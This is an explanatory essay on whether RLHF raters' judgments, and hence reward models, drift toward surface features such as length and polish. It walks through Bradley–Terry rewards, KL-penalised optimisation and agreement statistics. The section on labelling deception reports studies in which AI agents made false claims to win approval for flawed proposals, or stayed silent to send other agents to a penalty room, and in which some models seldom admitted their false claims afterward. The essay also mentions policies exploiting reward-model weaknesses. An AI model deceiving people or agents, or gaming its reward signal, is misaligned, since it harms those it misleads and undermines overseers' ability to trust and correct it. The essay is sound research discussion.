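# Why human oversight drifts toward surface features when abstract judgments are unreliable

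## What is the claim, and how do human ratings become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as whether an answer is helpful or a plan is sensible. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. Researchers introduced the method for game playing and robotics in 2017, and OpenAI applied it to summarising text in 2020 and to following general instructions in 2022, as Gehrmann recounts in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025). The ratings are a form of human oversight because the model learns to do more of what raters approve, so the quality of that oversight depends on what the raters are able to judge.

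Suppose an AI model writes two plans for replacing a hospital's appointment software. Plan A has headings, a timeline in a table and a confident summary, but it switches off the old system on a Friday, before anyone has checked that the bookings copied across. Plan B is four plain, slightly repetitive paragraphs, and it runs both systems side by side for two weeks. Ten raters get ten minutes each to choose between them. All of them can see at once that A is tidier. To find A's fault, a rater has to go through the steps in order and ask what happens on Monday morning if the copy failed. Say three raters do that and choose B, and the other seven choose A.

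### From a comparison to a reward

Developers ask for comparisons because most people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. But the training data usually includes only the choice, not the reason for it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give a real pair from a public dataset. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more careful in tone. The label doesn't show which of these qualities led to the choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against treating such labels as ground truth, since people make them under time pressure and may reward confidence in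 a wrong answer.

The next step is the reward model, usually a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Most developers fit it with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

x is the prompt, here the hospital's request. A and B are the two responses, r(x, A) is the reward model's score for response A, and P is the probability that a rater prefers A. The function σ turns any difference between scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the raters' choices as well as possible. If raters choose Plan A by seven votes to three, the best fit gives Plan A a lead of ln(7/3),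 or about 0.85. Adding 100 to every score for the same prompt would change no prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between scores.

A plan's soundness therefore affects its score only through the raters' votes. The three raters who found the fault reduced A's lead, but the score contains no other information about what they found. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooling many people's comparisons produces an aggregate score, not a neutral "human preference". A real reward model also has to score plans that no rater has seen, so it depends on whatever features predicted the votes across thousands of other pairs.

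Policy optimisation comes last. The policy is the model in training: it writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy toward responses with higher scores. Left unchecked, the policy can drift into exploiting weaknesses of the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The quantity they maximise is

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

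where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, state in the form used in much of the field: the best policy gives each response its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

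In the hospital example, lowering β amplifies the raters' majority preference. If the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, the optimal policy with β = 1 writes A 70% of the time, matching the raters' votes. With β = 0.5, the share of A rises to 84%. With β = 0.1, the odds of A are nearly 4,800 to one. Real training only approximates this optimum, but a modest preference among raters can become a near-certainty in the policy even when the reward model reproduces the votes perfectly.

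Some training methods work differently. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, though the comparisons are still its source of information about quality. In mathematics and other fields where a program can check the answer, a rater's impression matters much less. Developers also train models on scores for how well their responses meet a rubric, which is a list of written criteria.

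### The claim as four links

The hypothesis is that human oversight of this kind drifts toward what is easy to see. It needs four things to be true:

1. Raters agree with one another more on surface features, such as length, formatting and a confident tone, than on abstract judgments, such as whether a plan will work.
2. The verdict they share therefore leans toward surface features.
3. A reward model trained on those verdicts acquires the same lean.
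4. Optimising a policy against that reward model enlarges the lean.

Any of these could be false while the others hold. Raters can agree perfectly on which of two plans is longer without favoring the longer one. Their mistakes about substance might be random, and would then tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, leaving a weak but unbiased signal. A reward model might learn the difference between polish and soundness from pairs in which the plainer plan won. The penalty for moving away from the starting model might keep a small bias toward surface features from growing.

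Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gehrmann applies it to reward models, which gives a general reason to expect trouble at the last step. The four-link claim is narrower and easier to refute because it predicts which way the policy will go wrong, which Goodhart's law does not.

### What counts as a surface feature

A surface feature is a property of an output that a reader can notice without checking whether the output is right or works, such as length, headings, fluency or a confident tone. An abstract judgment concerns something not visible in the output, such as what its author intended, what purpose it serves, whether it is correct, or whether the plan would succeed. In the hospital example, the table is a surface feature. Seeing that the Friday switch-off is dangerous requires an abstract judgment, even though the word "Friday" is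 on the page.

Surface features are not always separate from quality. Clear structure can help make a plan good, because the staff who carry it out must be able to follow it. An answer may be longer because it includes a necessary step that the shorter one left out. Lamparth and colleagues count sycophancy as a surface feature, but telling flattery from honest agreement often requires knowing whether the user was right.

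They call a feature "spurious" if the expected true quality of a response does not change with it once the prompt and all the other listed features are held fixed. Otherwise the feature is "structurally relevant", as length can be when it correlates with true quality. They add that preference data alone cannot fully settle which features cause quality. If raters choose longer answers, length could be either useful or a distraction. A preference for long or well-formatted outputs is therefore weak evidence for the hypothesis until someone has checked the substance independently.

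### How to read an agreement figure

The first link is a statement about inter-rater agreement, and the usual statistics for it are easy to misread. Take two raters who each label half of 100 answers "good" and give the same label to 70 of them. Seventy percent sounds respectable, but two people tossing coins would match on about 50. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

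That gives (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4. The raters have covered 40% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement.

Now suppose two raters look for errors in 200 answers. Each says "no error" 90% of the time, and they agree on 170 answers, or 85%. Chance agreement is now much higher, at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, because two raters who usually say "no error" will usually match. Kappa falls to 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17. This low figure reflects real disagreement about which answers contain errors, since both raters flagged only 5 answers, and another 30 were flagged by just one of them.

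In 2001, the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed another statistic, AC1, which defines chance agreement differently. Its model assumes that raters classify easy cases correctly and guess at random on hard ones. For yes/no labels, the chance term is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the same 200 answers give an AC1 of (0.85 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or about 0.82.

| Two raters | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
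| Each says "good" half the time | 70% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Each says "no error" 90% of the time | 85% | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| Each says "no error" 90% of the time, at random | 82% | 0.00 | 0.78 |

Real studies produce gaps just as wide. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three people classify 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or communities. Almost all the trials randomised individuals. The raters agreed 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.04 and an AC1 of 0.88. Zec and colleagues conclude that AC1 might always be the appropriate choice. The bottom row of the table is a good reason to resist that advice. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, explain that AC1 can be positive even when raters answer independently at random, as long as they share the same skew. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood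 for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* finds Gwet's formula biased even under his own model of guessing. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main statistic in advance and reporting raw agreement and each label's frequency beside it.

Krippendorff's alpha, the third common statistic, is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with missing ratings and any number of raters, and on a five-point scale it can count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as larger than one between 4 and 5. For the yes/no cases above, it nearly equals kappa.

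The choice of agreement statistic matters when comparing judgments of surface and substance. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), 46 paid annotators graded search results. Pairs of annotators preferred the same one of two result lists 72.1% of the time, for a kappa of 0.421. Kappa was similar, at 0.411, when they judged whether a document fully answered the query, but they said yes only 11.8% of the time, so that kappa implies raw agreement of about 88%. AC1 on the same answers was 0.846. If one study reports AC1 for formatting and another reports kappa for plan quality, the gap between them may come entirely from the different statistics. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) advises against comparing even kappa values across studies, except in broad terms.

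### Agreement and accuracy

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement across raters or occasions. Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture, and testing it requires an outside standard. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) states, "Agreement on a distorted signal is agreement on distortion." If all ten raters had chosen the hospital's Plan A, for example, they would have agreed perfectly and the bookings would still be at risk.

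Some kinds of consistency do predict validity. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) tested language models as raters of patients' symptoms. The models' scores were highly consistent from one symptom to the next, but across raters this consistency was almost unrelated to validity (a correlation of 0.02). Validity was much more closely related to whether a rater gave the same scores when the question was reworded (0.71).

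Forecasting tournaments let researchers check human ratings against actual outcomes, an outside standard that plans usually lack. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,190 written rationales for predictions about world events. Other forecasters had rated each rationale's usefulness from 1 to 5 without seeing the accompanying probability, and the forecasts were later compared with what happened. The average rating correlated at 0.62 with length (the square root of the word count) but only 0.07 with forecast accuracy. Length had essentially no relation to accuracy. Individual raters agreed poorly, with an average kappa of 0.24, but their average ratings still tracked length closely because averaging reduces individual noise while preserving shared preferences.

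The same data also contain evidence that ratings partly tracked accuracy. A single forecast can fail through bad luck, which limits how strongly any score can correlate with accuracy, although a score that language models built from reasoning patterns in the same rationales reached 0.23. Raters also tended to favour the kinds of reasoning that went with accurate forecasts. Among the 141 forecasters with at least ten rated rationales, a forecaster's average rating correlated with accuracy at 0.40. In a separate analysis across seasons, forecasters who wrote longer rationales also tended to do better, with a correlation of about 0.30, though the performance measure also gave credit for answering more questions.

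## Do raters agree more on surface features than on intent and quality?

The best test would have the same people rate the same outputs for surface features and for intent and quality, and measure agreement on each with the same statistic. Few studies do this, because researchers usually measure agreement to show that their labels are reliable, not to compare kinds of judgment. The results are mixed. Raters often disagree about quality, but they sometimes agree more about whether an answer is correct than about how wordy it is, and two specialists can agree closely about whether a model's answer was deceptive.

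### Fifty-three readers and 300 essays

Teachers met the problem long before AI developers did. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, a study for the Educational Testing Service in the United States, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) collected grades from 53 readers on 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. The researchers left the grading uncontrolled because they wanted to find out why people disagree. On a nine-grade scale, 94% of the papers received at least seven different grades, and none received fewer than five. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31.

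More than half of the variation in grades was either random or specific to one reader. In the rest, Diederich and colleagues found a common core of agreement about general merit, along with five "schools of thought". They identified the schools by factor analysis, which here groups readers whose grades rise and fall together. *Review Essay* (Haswell, 2014) lists the five factors as ideas, mechanics, organisation, wording and flavour. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, so the disagreement didn't simply follow professional lines.

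The factor names are an interpretation of patterns in the grades and comments. Later scholars criticised the study as reductive, and Haswell counts himself among them. But he defends its purpose, arguing that Diederich intended the factors as a shared vocabulary to help teachers settle their differences, not as a formula for marking papers.

Mechanics is close to a pure surface feature, because a reader can spot a spelling mistake without following the argument, while judging ideas is abstract. An overall grade can't show whether two readers would have counted the same number of spelling mistakes. But the schools of thought suggest that two readers who both see the mistakes can still disagree about how much they matter. Making the mistakes easier to see would not resolve that disagreement, which is a different problem from the one in the first link.

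Disagreement on this scale need not make a pooled rating unstable, either. If any two readers correlate at r, the average of k readers has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

which is the correlation to expect with the average of another k readers of the same kind. With r at 0.31, three readers give a reliability of 0.57 and 53 readers give 0.96. Developers also pool ratings from many people. Low agreement between individuals is therefore not enough to turn a training signal toward surface features, and a great deal depends on what the shared part of the ratings consists of.

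### More agreement on correctness than on wordiness

The main counterexample to the first link comes from data that developers collected to train reward models. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset from the chip company Nvidia, for which about 1,000 US-based annotators scored AI responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. At least three people rated each response. The paper measures agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap.

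| Attribute | Kappa, first collection | Kappa, after improvements | Kappa, final data | Spread of final scores (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1.27 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 1.27 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.65 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.76 |

At every stage in this table, raters agreed more on correctness than on verbosity, so they do not always agree more on what they can see at a glance.

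Several things changed between the first two columns of figures. Wang and colleagues worked with Scale AI, which supplied the annotators, to settle how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, such as whether coherence should take earlier turns of the conversation into account and how to score helpfulness when the request was unclear. When three raters' helpfulness scores were more than two points apart, two more people rated the response, and the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most closely. Scale AI also removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. For the final data, the researchers dropped any pair of responses on which helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points, removing about 10% of the samples. In total, they excluded about half of all annotations.

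It is therefore hard to tell how much the clearer guidelines raised agreement. Kappa for coherence more than doubled. The guidelines would explain this if some raters had been scoring the last reply and others the whole conversation, but discarding the people who disagreed would also have raised kappa. The last step is easier to interpret because it selected directly for agreement on helpfulness. Kappa rose by 0.085 for helpfulness and only 0.012 for verbosity. It also rose for correctness, as expected given that correctness and helpfulness scores correlate at 0.94. Agreement on helpfulness and correctness was already ahead in the first collection, and these steps widened the lead.

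Helpfulness has a higher kappa than verbosity partly because the responses differed much more in helpfulness. Weighted kappa compares the average squared gap between two raters with the gap expected by chance, which grows with the spread of the scores. Kappa can therefore be higher for helpfulness even if raters are equally far apart on both attributes. The typical gap between two raters is the standard deviation multiplied by √(2(1 − kappa)), which from the table's figures is 0.82 points for helpfulness and 0.72 for verbosity. If the published spreads describe averages of three raters instead of individual scores, both gaps are just under 0.9. Either way, raters were about equally far apart on the two attributes.

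That weakens the dataset as evidence about human perception, but not as evidence about training. A reward model learns from the differences between responses that raters report consistently, and these raters were more consistent about helpfulness than about verbosity. Verbosity also differs from length, since two people who agree on which of two answers is longer may still rate its verbosity 2 and 3 because they have different ideas of how much is too much.

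High agreement on correctness doesn't show that the raters were right. Wang and colleagues excluded prompts containing code because the annotators lacked the expertise to judge it, which removed many of the cases where correctness would have been hardest to check. They attribute the close relation between correctness and helpfulness to the quality of the responses. When nearly every answer is coherent, they argue, factual accuracy determines which is more helpful. But raters who scored both from one general impression would produce the same correlation. The helpfulness ratings didn't mainly reflect length. They correlated at only 0.06 with verbosity and 0.08 with the number of characters, compared with 0.26 and 0.20 in the dataset's predecessor. Careful data collection seems able to produce ratings that don't favor length, at least on questions that ordinary raters can judge.

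### Labelling deception

Intent should be harder to judge than helpfulness. To call a statement deceptive in the ordinary sense, a rater has to judge what the speaker knew and what the statement was for, and neither is visible in the text. Several research groups that recently needed people to label deception in AI transcripts got usable labels largely by asking about something observable instead of intent.

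Smith, Guo and colleagues (*Inter-Agent Influence*, 2026) had one AI agent try to win another's approval for a flawed proposal, such as code with a security hole. They hired members of the public through Prolific, an online service that recruits research participants, to check the automated scoring of the transcripts. The instructions defined a false claim as a statement of fact that the source documents contradict. Opinions, selective quotation and omissions did not count. Raters did not have to guess what the agent believed, but they did have to compare its messages with a privacy policy, a set of test results or a research protocol.

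Smith and colleagues asked the agents after each run whether they had said anything they thought was false. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged this in 18% of the runs where it had made false claims, while Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged it in all of them. Because self-reports vary this much between models, they are a poor substitute for a rater's judgment of intent.

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) used a game to test whether an AI agent would warn others about a bad room. Four agents each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, the fourth deducts a point, and only one agent knows which room to avoid. Three people classified that agent's conduct in 24 games, three for each model tested, using the same rules as an automated classifier. The rules covered how clearly the agent had identified the bad room, whether it had proposed that room to someone else, and whether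 it had endorsed another agent's plan that sent someone there. Staying silent counted as deceptive. The raters had to ignore the agent's private notes, even where it had stated its purpose in them outright.

The third study, *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), used scenarios that put a model under pressure to mislead, such as a financial adviser with a reason to misrepresent risk. The model wrote a "thought" and then a response. Two specialists in AI deception independently labelled 600 outputs as deceptive or honest, then settled their disagreements by discussion. Cai and colleagues built their automated method to look for facts that a response leaves out, distorts, avoids or obscures because, in their view, nobody yet knows how to measure from text alone whether a model knowingly chose to deceive.

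| Study | Raters | Material | What they labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 247 crowd workers | 300 transcripts | Influence techniques and false claims, with written definitions | Kappa 0.45, with an automated scorer |
| Casey and colleagues | 3 annotators | 24 games | Eight kinds of conduct, set by what the agent disclosed and proposed | Alpha 0.71 |
| Cai and colleagues | 2 deception researchers | 600 outputs | Deceptive or honest | Kappa 0.87 for thoughts, 0.84 for responses |

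These figures are too different in kind to rank precisely. The crowd workers' kappa compares people with a program, while the other two compare people with one another. The alpha of 0.71 has wide uncertainty because it comes from only 24 games. Kappa also depends on the share of positive cases. In *AVCORP* (2026), another study of deception, two raters could agree on 199 of 200 judgments and still have a kappa of zero, because one of them had passed every item. Cai and colleagues' sample did not have this problem, since about 40% of the thoughts in it were deceptive.

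Even so, a simple division between surface and abstract judgments doesn't easily explain the range. All three groups judged deception, but their agreement varied from moderate to very high. The specialists had the facts in a short scenario and only two labels to choose from, while the crowd workers had to search a conversation and its source documents. The specialists may have agreed partly because they share a theory of deception that other people would dispute. A kappa of 0.87 can't rule that out, but it does show that a judgment can be both abstract and consistent.

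Comparisons within a single study give mixed results. In *PerSo* (2026), three annotators labelled dialogues in which one person tries to persuade another. Agreement, measured with a multi-rater kappa, was 0.91 on belief, 0.71 on intent and 0.62 on emotion. None of these is a surface feature, yet agreement was 0.29 higher on belief than on emotion. The annotators also rated answer quality, but nearly all their scores were close to the maximum, so agreement coefficients would have been of little use.

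Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the first link more support in *TraceML*. They labelled successive versions of machine-learning code, recording what each edit did, what it was for, how much code it changed and what happened to the score. When they compared their labelling models with a separate annotator, agreement was lowest on what the edit was for, though it held up when they merged the purposes into three broad classes. Two people might have agreed more or less than a model and an annotator did. Still, as the hypothesis predicts, agreement was higher on what had changed than on why.

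### Whether to act, and why not

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separated a decision from the reason for it. Each of its 156 scenarios describes an instruction to an AI agent and one action the agent proposes. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent might propose to delete one permanently. Three computer-science students chose among four labels, each with a written definition: act now, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse.

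Krippendorff's alpha was 0.543 on whether the agent should act at all and 0.437 across the four labels. The 95% interval for alpha was 0.007 to 0.415 on the students' reasons for holding back, based on the 59 scenarios where these could be compared. This looks like good evidence that people agree more on decisions than on the reasons for them.

Alpha for the reasons is low partly because the labels are skewed. Of the 80 scenarios in which a majority wanted the agent to hold back, 71 called for permission, eight for a missing fact and one for refusal. Alpha falls with this kind of skew, as kappa does. Pochampally also compared each student with the other two in cases where those two agreed. The student matched them on whether to act 82% to 90% of the time. When all three wanted the agent to hold back, the student matched them on the reason 73% to 95% of the time, with fewer than 50 cases behind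 each figure. The difference between agreement on whether to act and agreement on the reason is much less clear in these results. Deciding whether an agent has enough permission to act is also an abstract judgment.

Refusal figured in more disagreements than its frequency would predict. Five of the seven scenarios without a majority included at least one vote to refuse. Language models also seem to have had trouble distinguishing refusing from asking for permission. When two models read the reasons other models had written for their choices, both classified 41 of 146 refusals as really being about missing permission.

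In other scenarios, students differed on what an assistant may do on its own initiative. In one pair, an agent proposes to move a meeting. One user has asked for exactly that, while the other has asked only to be told about calendar conflicts. Across 12 such pairs, the share of votes for acting fell from 81% to 53% when the user had asked for something narrower. The drop was 8 percentage points for one student and 58 for another. The students may have had different standards for delegation, or may have read the instructions differently.

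The students also seem to have overlooked gaps that were visible in the text. Twelve scenarios deliberately left out a fact that the agent needed, and the intended answer was to ask for it. A majority of the students asked for the fact in eight scenarios and told the agent to act in three, and they split three ways in the other. The ten language models in the study asked for it in all 600 attempts.

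In a final experiment, Pochampally looked at the scenarios and then wrote a three-line rule: ask for permission if certain risky words appear, ask for information if certain phrases appear, and otherwise act. The rule matched the students' majority label 69% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models. But its decision changed in only nine of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important respect, such as whether a deletion could be undone. Pochampally built the rule as a counterexample, so it provides little evidence about how people or models decide, but it shows that surface wording can predict labels that people reached by an abstract judgment.

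### Unclear questions, costly checks and different values

In the opening example, seven raters chose the hospital's tidy Plan A and three chose the safer Plan B. They may have disagreed for any of three reasons. The question may have been unclear, because "better" could mean easier to follow or more likely to work, and two raters who agreed on every fact could answer it differently. The check may have been too demanding, because tracing the consequences of a failed copy takes time and some experience of software projects. Or the raters may have had different values. Someone who fully understood the risk in Plan A might still accept it to spare the staff two weeks of running both systems.

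These causes have different remedies, so it is possible to tell them apart. A more precise rule should reduce disagreement that comes from an unclear question. More time, expertise or access to the facts should help when the answer is hard to check. Neither remedy will make people want the same things, although a precise rule can hide a difference in values by specifying which answer everyone should give.

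The game study gives good evidence that unclear questions cause disagreement. Casey and colleagues traced most of the remaining disagreement to two questions the rules left open: who had first proposed sending an agent to the bad room, and whether a deceptive act still counted if the agent later gave a warning. Writing down an answer to each would settle both. Unclear questions could also explain the low agreement on verbosity and coherence in the Nvidia data, since making a feature easy to see doesn't help much if raters have no common scale. That low agreement is hard to explain by surface features alone.

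Crowd workers plausibly did worse than specialists because checking claims takes time and effort. The definition of a false claim was explicit, so vagueness is unlikely to be the full explanation. But the two groups also differed in training, material and number of labels, and their agreement figures measure different things. Researchers also removed code from the Nvidia prompts, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it, because nobody reported how well the annotators would have agreed on the removed prompts.

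Different values are the most natural explanation for the disagreement in the 1961 essay grades, because readers graded the same papers in patterns that matched different ideas of good writing. But the readers had no common instructions, and some of this apparent difference in values might have disappeared if someone had told them to grade the argument and ignore the spelling.

The three sources explain more of the evidence than "surface versus abstract" does. The surface/abstract distinction correctly predicts the low agreement on the purpose of code edits, but it gets the order of correctness and verbosity wrong. It also doesn't explain why agreement about deception varies so widely or why belief is easier to label than emotion. The comparison is unfair, though, because with three causes to choose from, it is easy to find one that fits almost any result after the fact. A fair test would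 give comparable raters the same transcripts and vary the wording, the time limit and access to the facts one at a time. The Nvidia team came closest by measuring agreement before and after a set of changes, but it made those changes together.

The distinction between surface and abstract judgments still holds in a weaker form. Raters can notice a surface feature without checking anything, so the judgments that take a lot of work to check are abstract ones, though some abstract judgments are quick. Seeing that a reply contradicts a sentence in the prompt may take seconds, while finding out whether a hospital can change its software safely may take days. On this view, raters agree less about plans than about headings mostly because plans take more work to check, and the gap should narrow when somebody does that work for them or makes it easier.

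However, difficult checks don't always reduce agreement. They do so when some raters complete them and others don't. In the hospital example, three of the ten raters had found the fault, so two raters picked at random would choose the same plan 53% of the time. If the fault had been too hard for any of them to find, agreement might have been higher, because the raters may all have relied on the same visible features.

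## Can experts judge a plan before it is carried out?

Raters can agree about a plan and still be wrong, so someone has to check their judgments against the outcome. This is rarely possible with rival plans. A hospital, for example, carries out the plan it prefers and never learns how the other would have gone. Two studies from Stanford University avoided this problem for research ideas. Experts scored the ideas before anyone carried them out. Other researchers then carried out some of the ideas, which were assigned to them at random, and another round of reviewers scored the results.

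### What reviewers rewarded in a proposal

The first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), collected one idea each from 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and compared them with ideas from an AI system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing which came from people, spending about half an hour on each. They gave scores from 1 to 10 for novelty, excitement, feasibility and expected effectiveness, plus an overall score.

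Reviewers' overall scores correlated at 0.854 with excitement, 0.725 with novelty and 0.642 with expected effectiveness, but only 0.097 with feasibility. Reviewers did see differences in feasibility, since those scores varied about as much as the novelty scores, but the differences were almost unrelated to their overall ratings.

Favoring novelty is not the same as favoring surface features, because a reviewer has to know what others have published to tell whether an idea is new. In 80 of the 298 reviews, the reviewer linked to earlier papers to dispute an idea's originality. The review form also followed those of AI conferences, which prize novelty. The correlations are therefore better evidence of what reviewers valued than of what they could detect. Even so, training a model on such scores would do little to encourage it to propose feasible work.

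Reviewers also agreed very little. Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarters of ideas, and checked those rankings against the other half's. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, agreement was 71.9% for papers about language models submitted to ICLR 2024, a major AI conference, where reviewers could read the experimental results.

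### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

The second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first. Each researcher chose preferred topics and then received an idea at random. People had written 19 of the ideas, and the AI system had generated the other 24. The researchers could adjust details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers then scored the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

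| Mean score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores on all four, but those differences were not statistically significant when each idea counted once. Several became significant when each of the 181 reviews counted separately, which is a weaker test because the four or five reviews of the same project are not independent. The study therefore shows that the first reviewers overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but it doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

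Chance probably made that mistake look larger than it was. Across all the ideas in the first study, AI ideas led human ideas by only about 0.4 points on expected effectiveness. Among the 43 ideas that researchers later carried out, the lead was 1.17. Some of the extra lead was probably luck in which reviewers an idea got, and that luck disappears when new reviewers score the work. But even if all of the extra lead was luck, it would explain only about 0.8 of the 1.83 points by which the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores.

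There is little sign that reviewers picked out the best AI ideas, which they could have done even while overrating AI ideas as a group. Effectiveness scores from before and after execution correlated at 0.17 among the AI ideas and 0.02 among the human ones. Excitement scores for the AI ideas correlated at −0.32. These samples are small. With 24 ideas, the 95% interval around 0.17 runs from about −0.25 to 0.54, so reviewers may still have had moderate foresight. Noise in the scores also pulls correlations toward zero, and each proposal had only two to four reviewers. A large panel of the same kind of experts might have predicted the results better.

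### What the first reviewers had missed

Many reviewers of the proposals knew that they were guessing. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough", and that its value depended entirely on the results. A score given on that condition reflects how good the paper would be if the experiments succeeded, more than how likely they are to succeed. Reviewers of the finished work could see whether the method had succeeded. One AI idea, for example, did little better than a simple prompt asking for empathy.

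Nobody could have predicted that result from the proposal, but reviewers could have found other faults. Reviewers of the executed projects criticised missing comparisons with standard methods, heavy computing requirements and poor generality. Reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked these problems, even though each proposal included a step-by-step experiment plan. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that didn't exist. These faults, like the hospital's Friday switch-off, take some work to find.

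The results don't show that polish misled the reviewers. Before the first study, Si and colleagues had a language model rewrite every proposal in the same style, and one of the researchers checked that the human ideas kept their content. In a small test afterward, experts identified the AI proposals no better than chance. But the AI proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902, so length may still have influenced the reviewers.

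Ambitious promises may also have raised the AI ideas' initial scores. Six of these ideas called for human evaluation, but the researchers who executed them used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. One of the six had earned high marks for excitement partly because it promised an analysis with native speakers of several languages. Any reader can see such a promise, but it takes some work to find out whether a small team could keep it. When Si and colleagues removed all six ideas from the analysis, however, the scores of the remaining AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. The two studies are evidence that experts are poor at predicting how a plan will turn out, but they don't establish why.

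### Preferences between plans that nobody carried out

Carrying out research ideas is expensive, so most studies only collect experts' opinions of them. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write research plans, rewarding it for meeting criteria drawn from published papers. They then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare its plans with those the same model wrote before training. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 research goals, with 45 minutes for each judgment.

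The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of these annotations. It won 77% of comparisons on meeting the stated requirements, and 73% on both soundness and which plan would lead to better results. It won only 44% on clarity and 36% on feasibility, which the instructions defined as having fewer unnecessary steps and less unnecessary complexity. So in at least about a third of the judgments, an expert preferred the trained model's plan without finding it more feasible. That may be reasonable, since a researcher can cut extra steps from a thorough plan more easily than add rigour to a vague one. But as in the first Stanford study, a plan could win overall while doing badly on feasibility.

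The 73% figure for better results is a forecast, and the Stanford reviewers' forecasts correlated only weakly with what happened. This comparison has an advantage over theirs because both plans came from versions of the same model, so a general tendency to overrate AI proposals would have helped both. Goel and colleagues also penalised plans longer than 750 words during training, which limited how much the model could gain by writing more.

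All three experts preferred the same plan for 33 of the 100 goals, choosing the trained model's plan 31 times and the original model's twice. If each expert had picked the trained model's plan with a probability of 70% regardless of the goal, they would have been unanimous on about 37 goals, split 34 to 3. By this rough calculation, the experts shared a general preference for the trained model's plans but did not agree on which particular plans deserved it. Tied scores may hide some further agreement.

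The paper's kappa of 0.297 measures how well the majority verdict of these experts agreed with that of three AI judges on which plan was better overall, not how well the experts agreed with each other. The two majorities matched 69% of the time. The kappa is much lower than this raw figure because a judge that always chose the trained model's plan would probably have matched the experts about as often. Individually, the AI judges' kappas against the experts ranged from 0.08 for Claude 4 Sonnet to 0.44 for GPT-5-Thinking.

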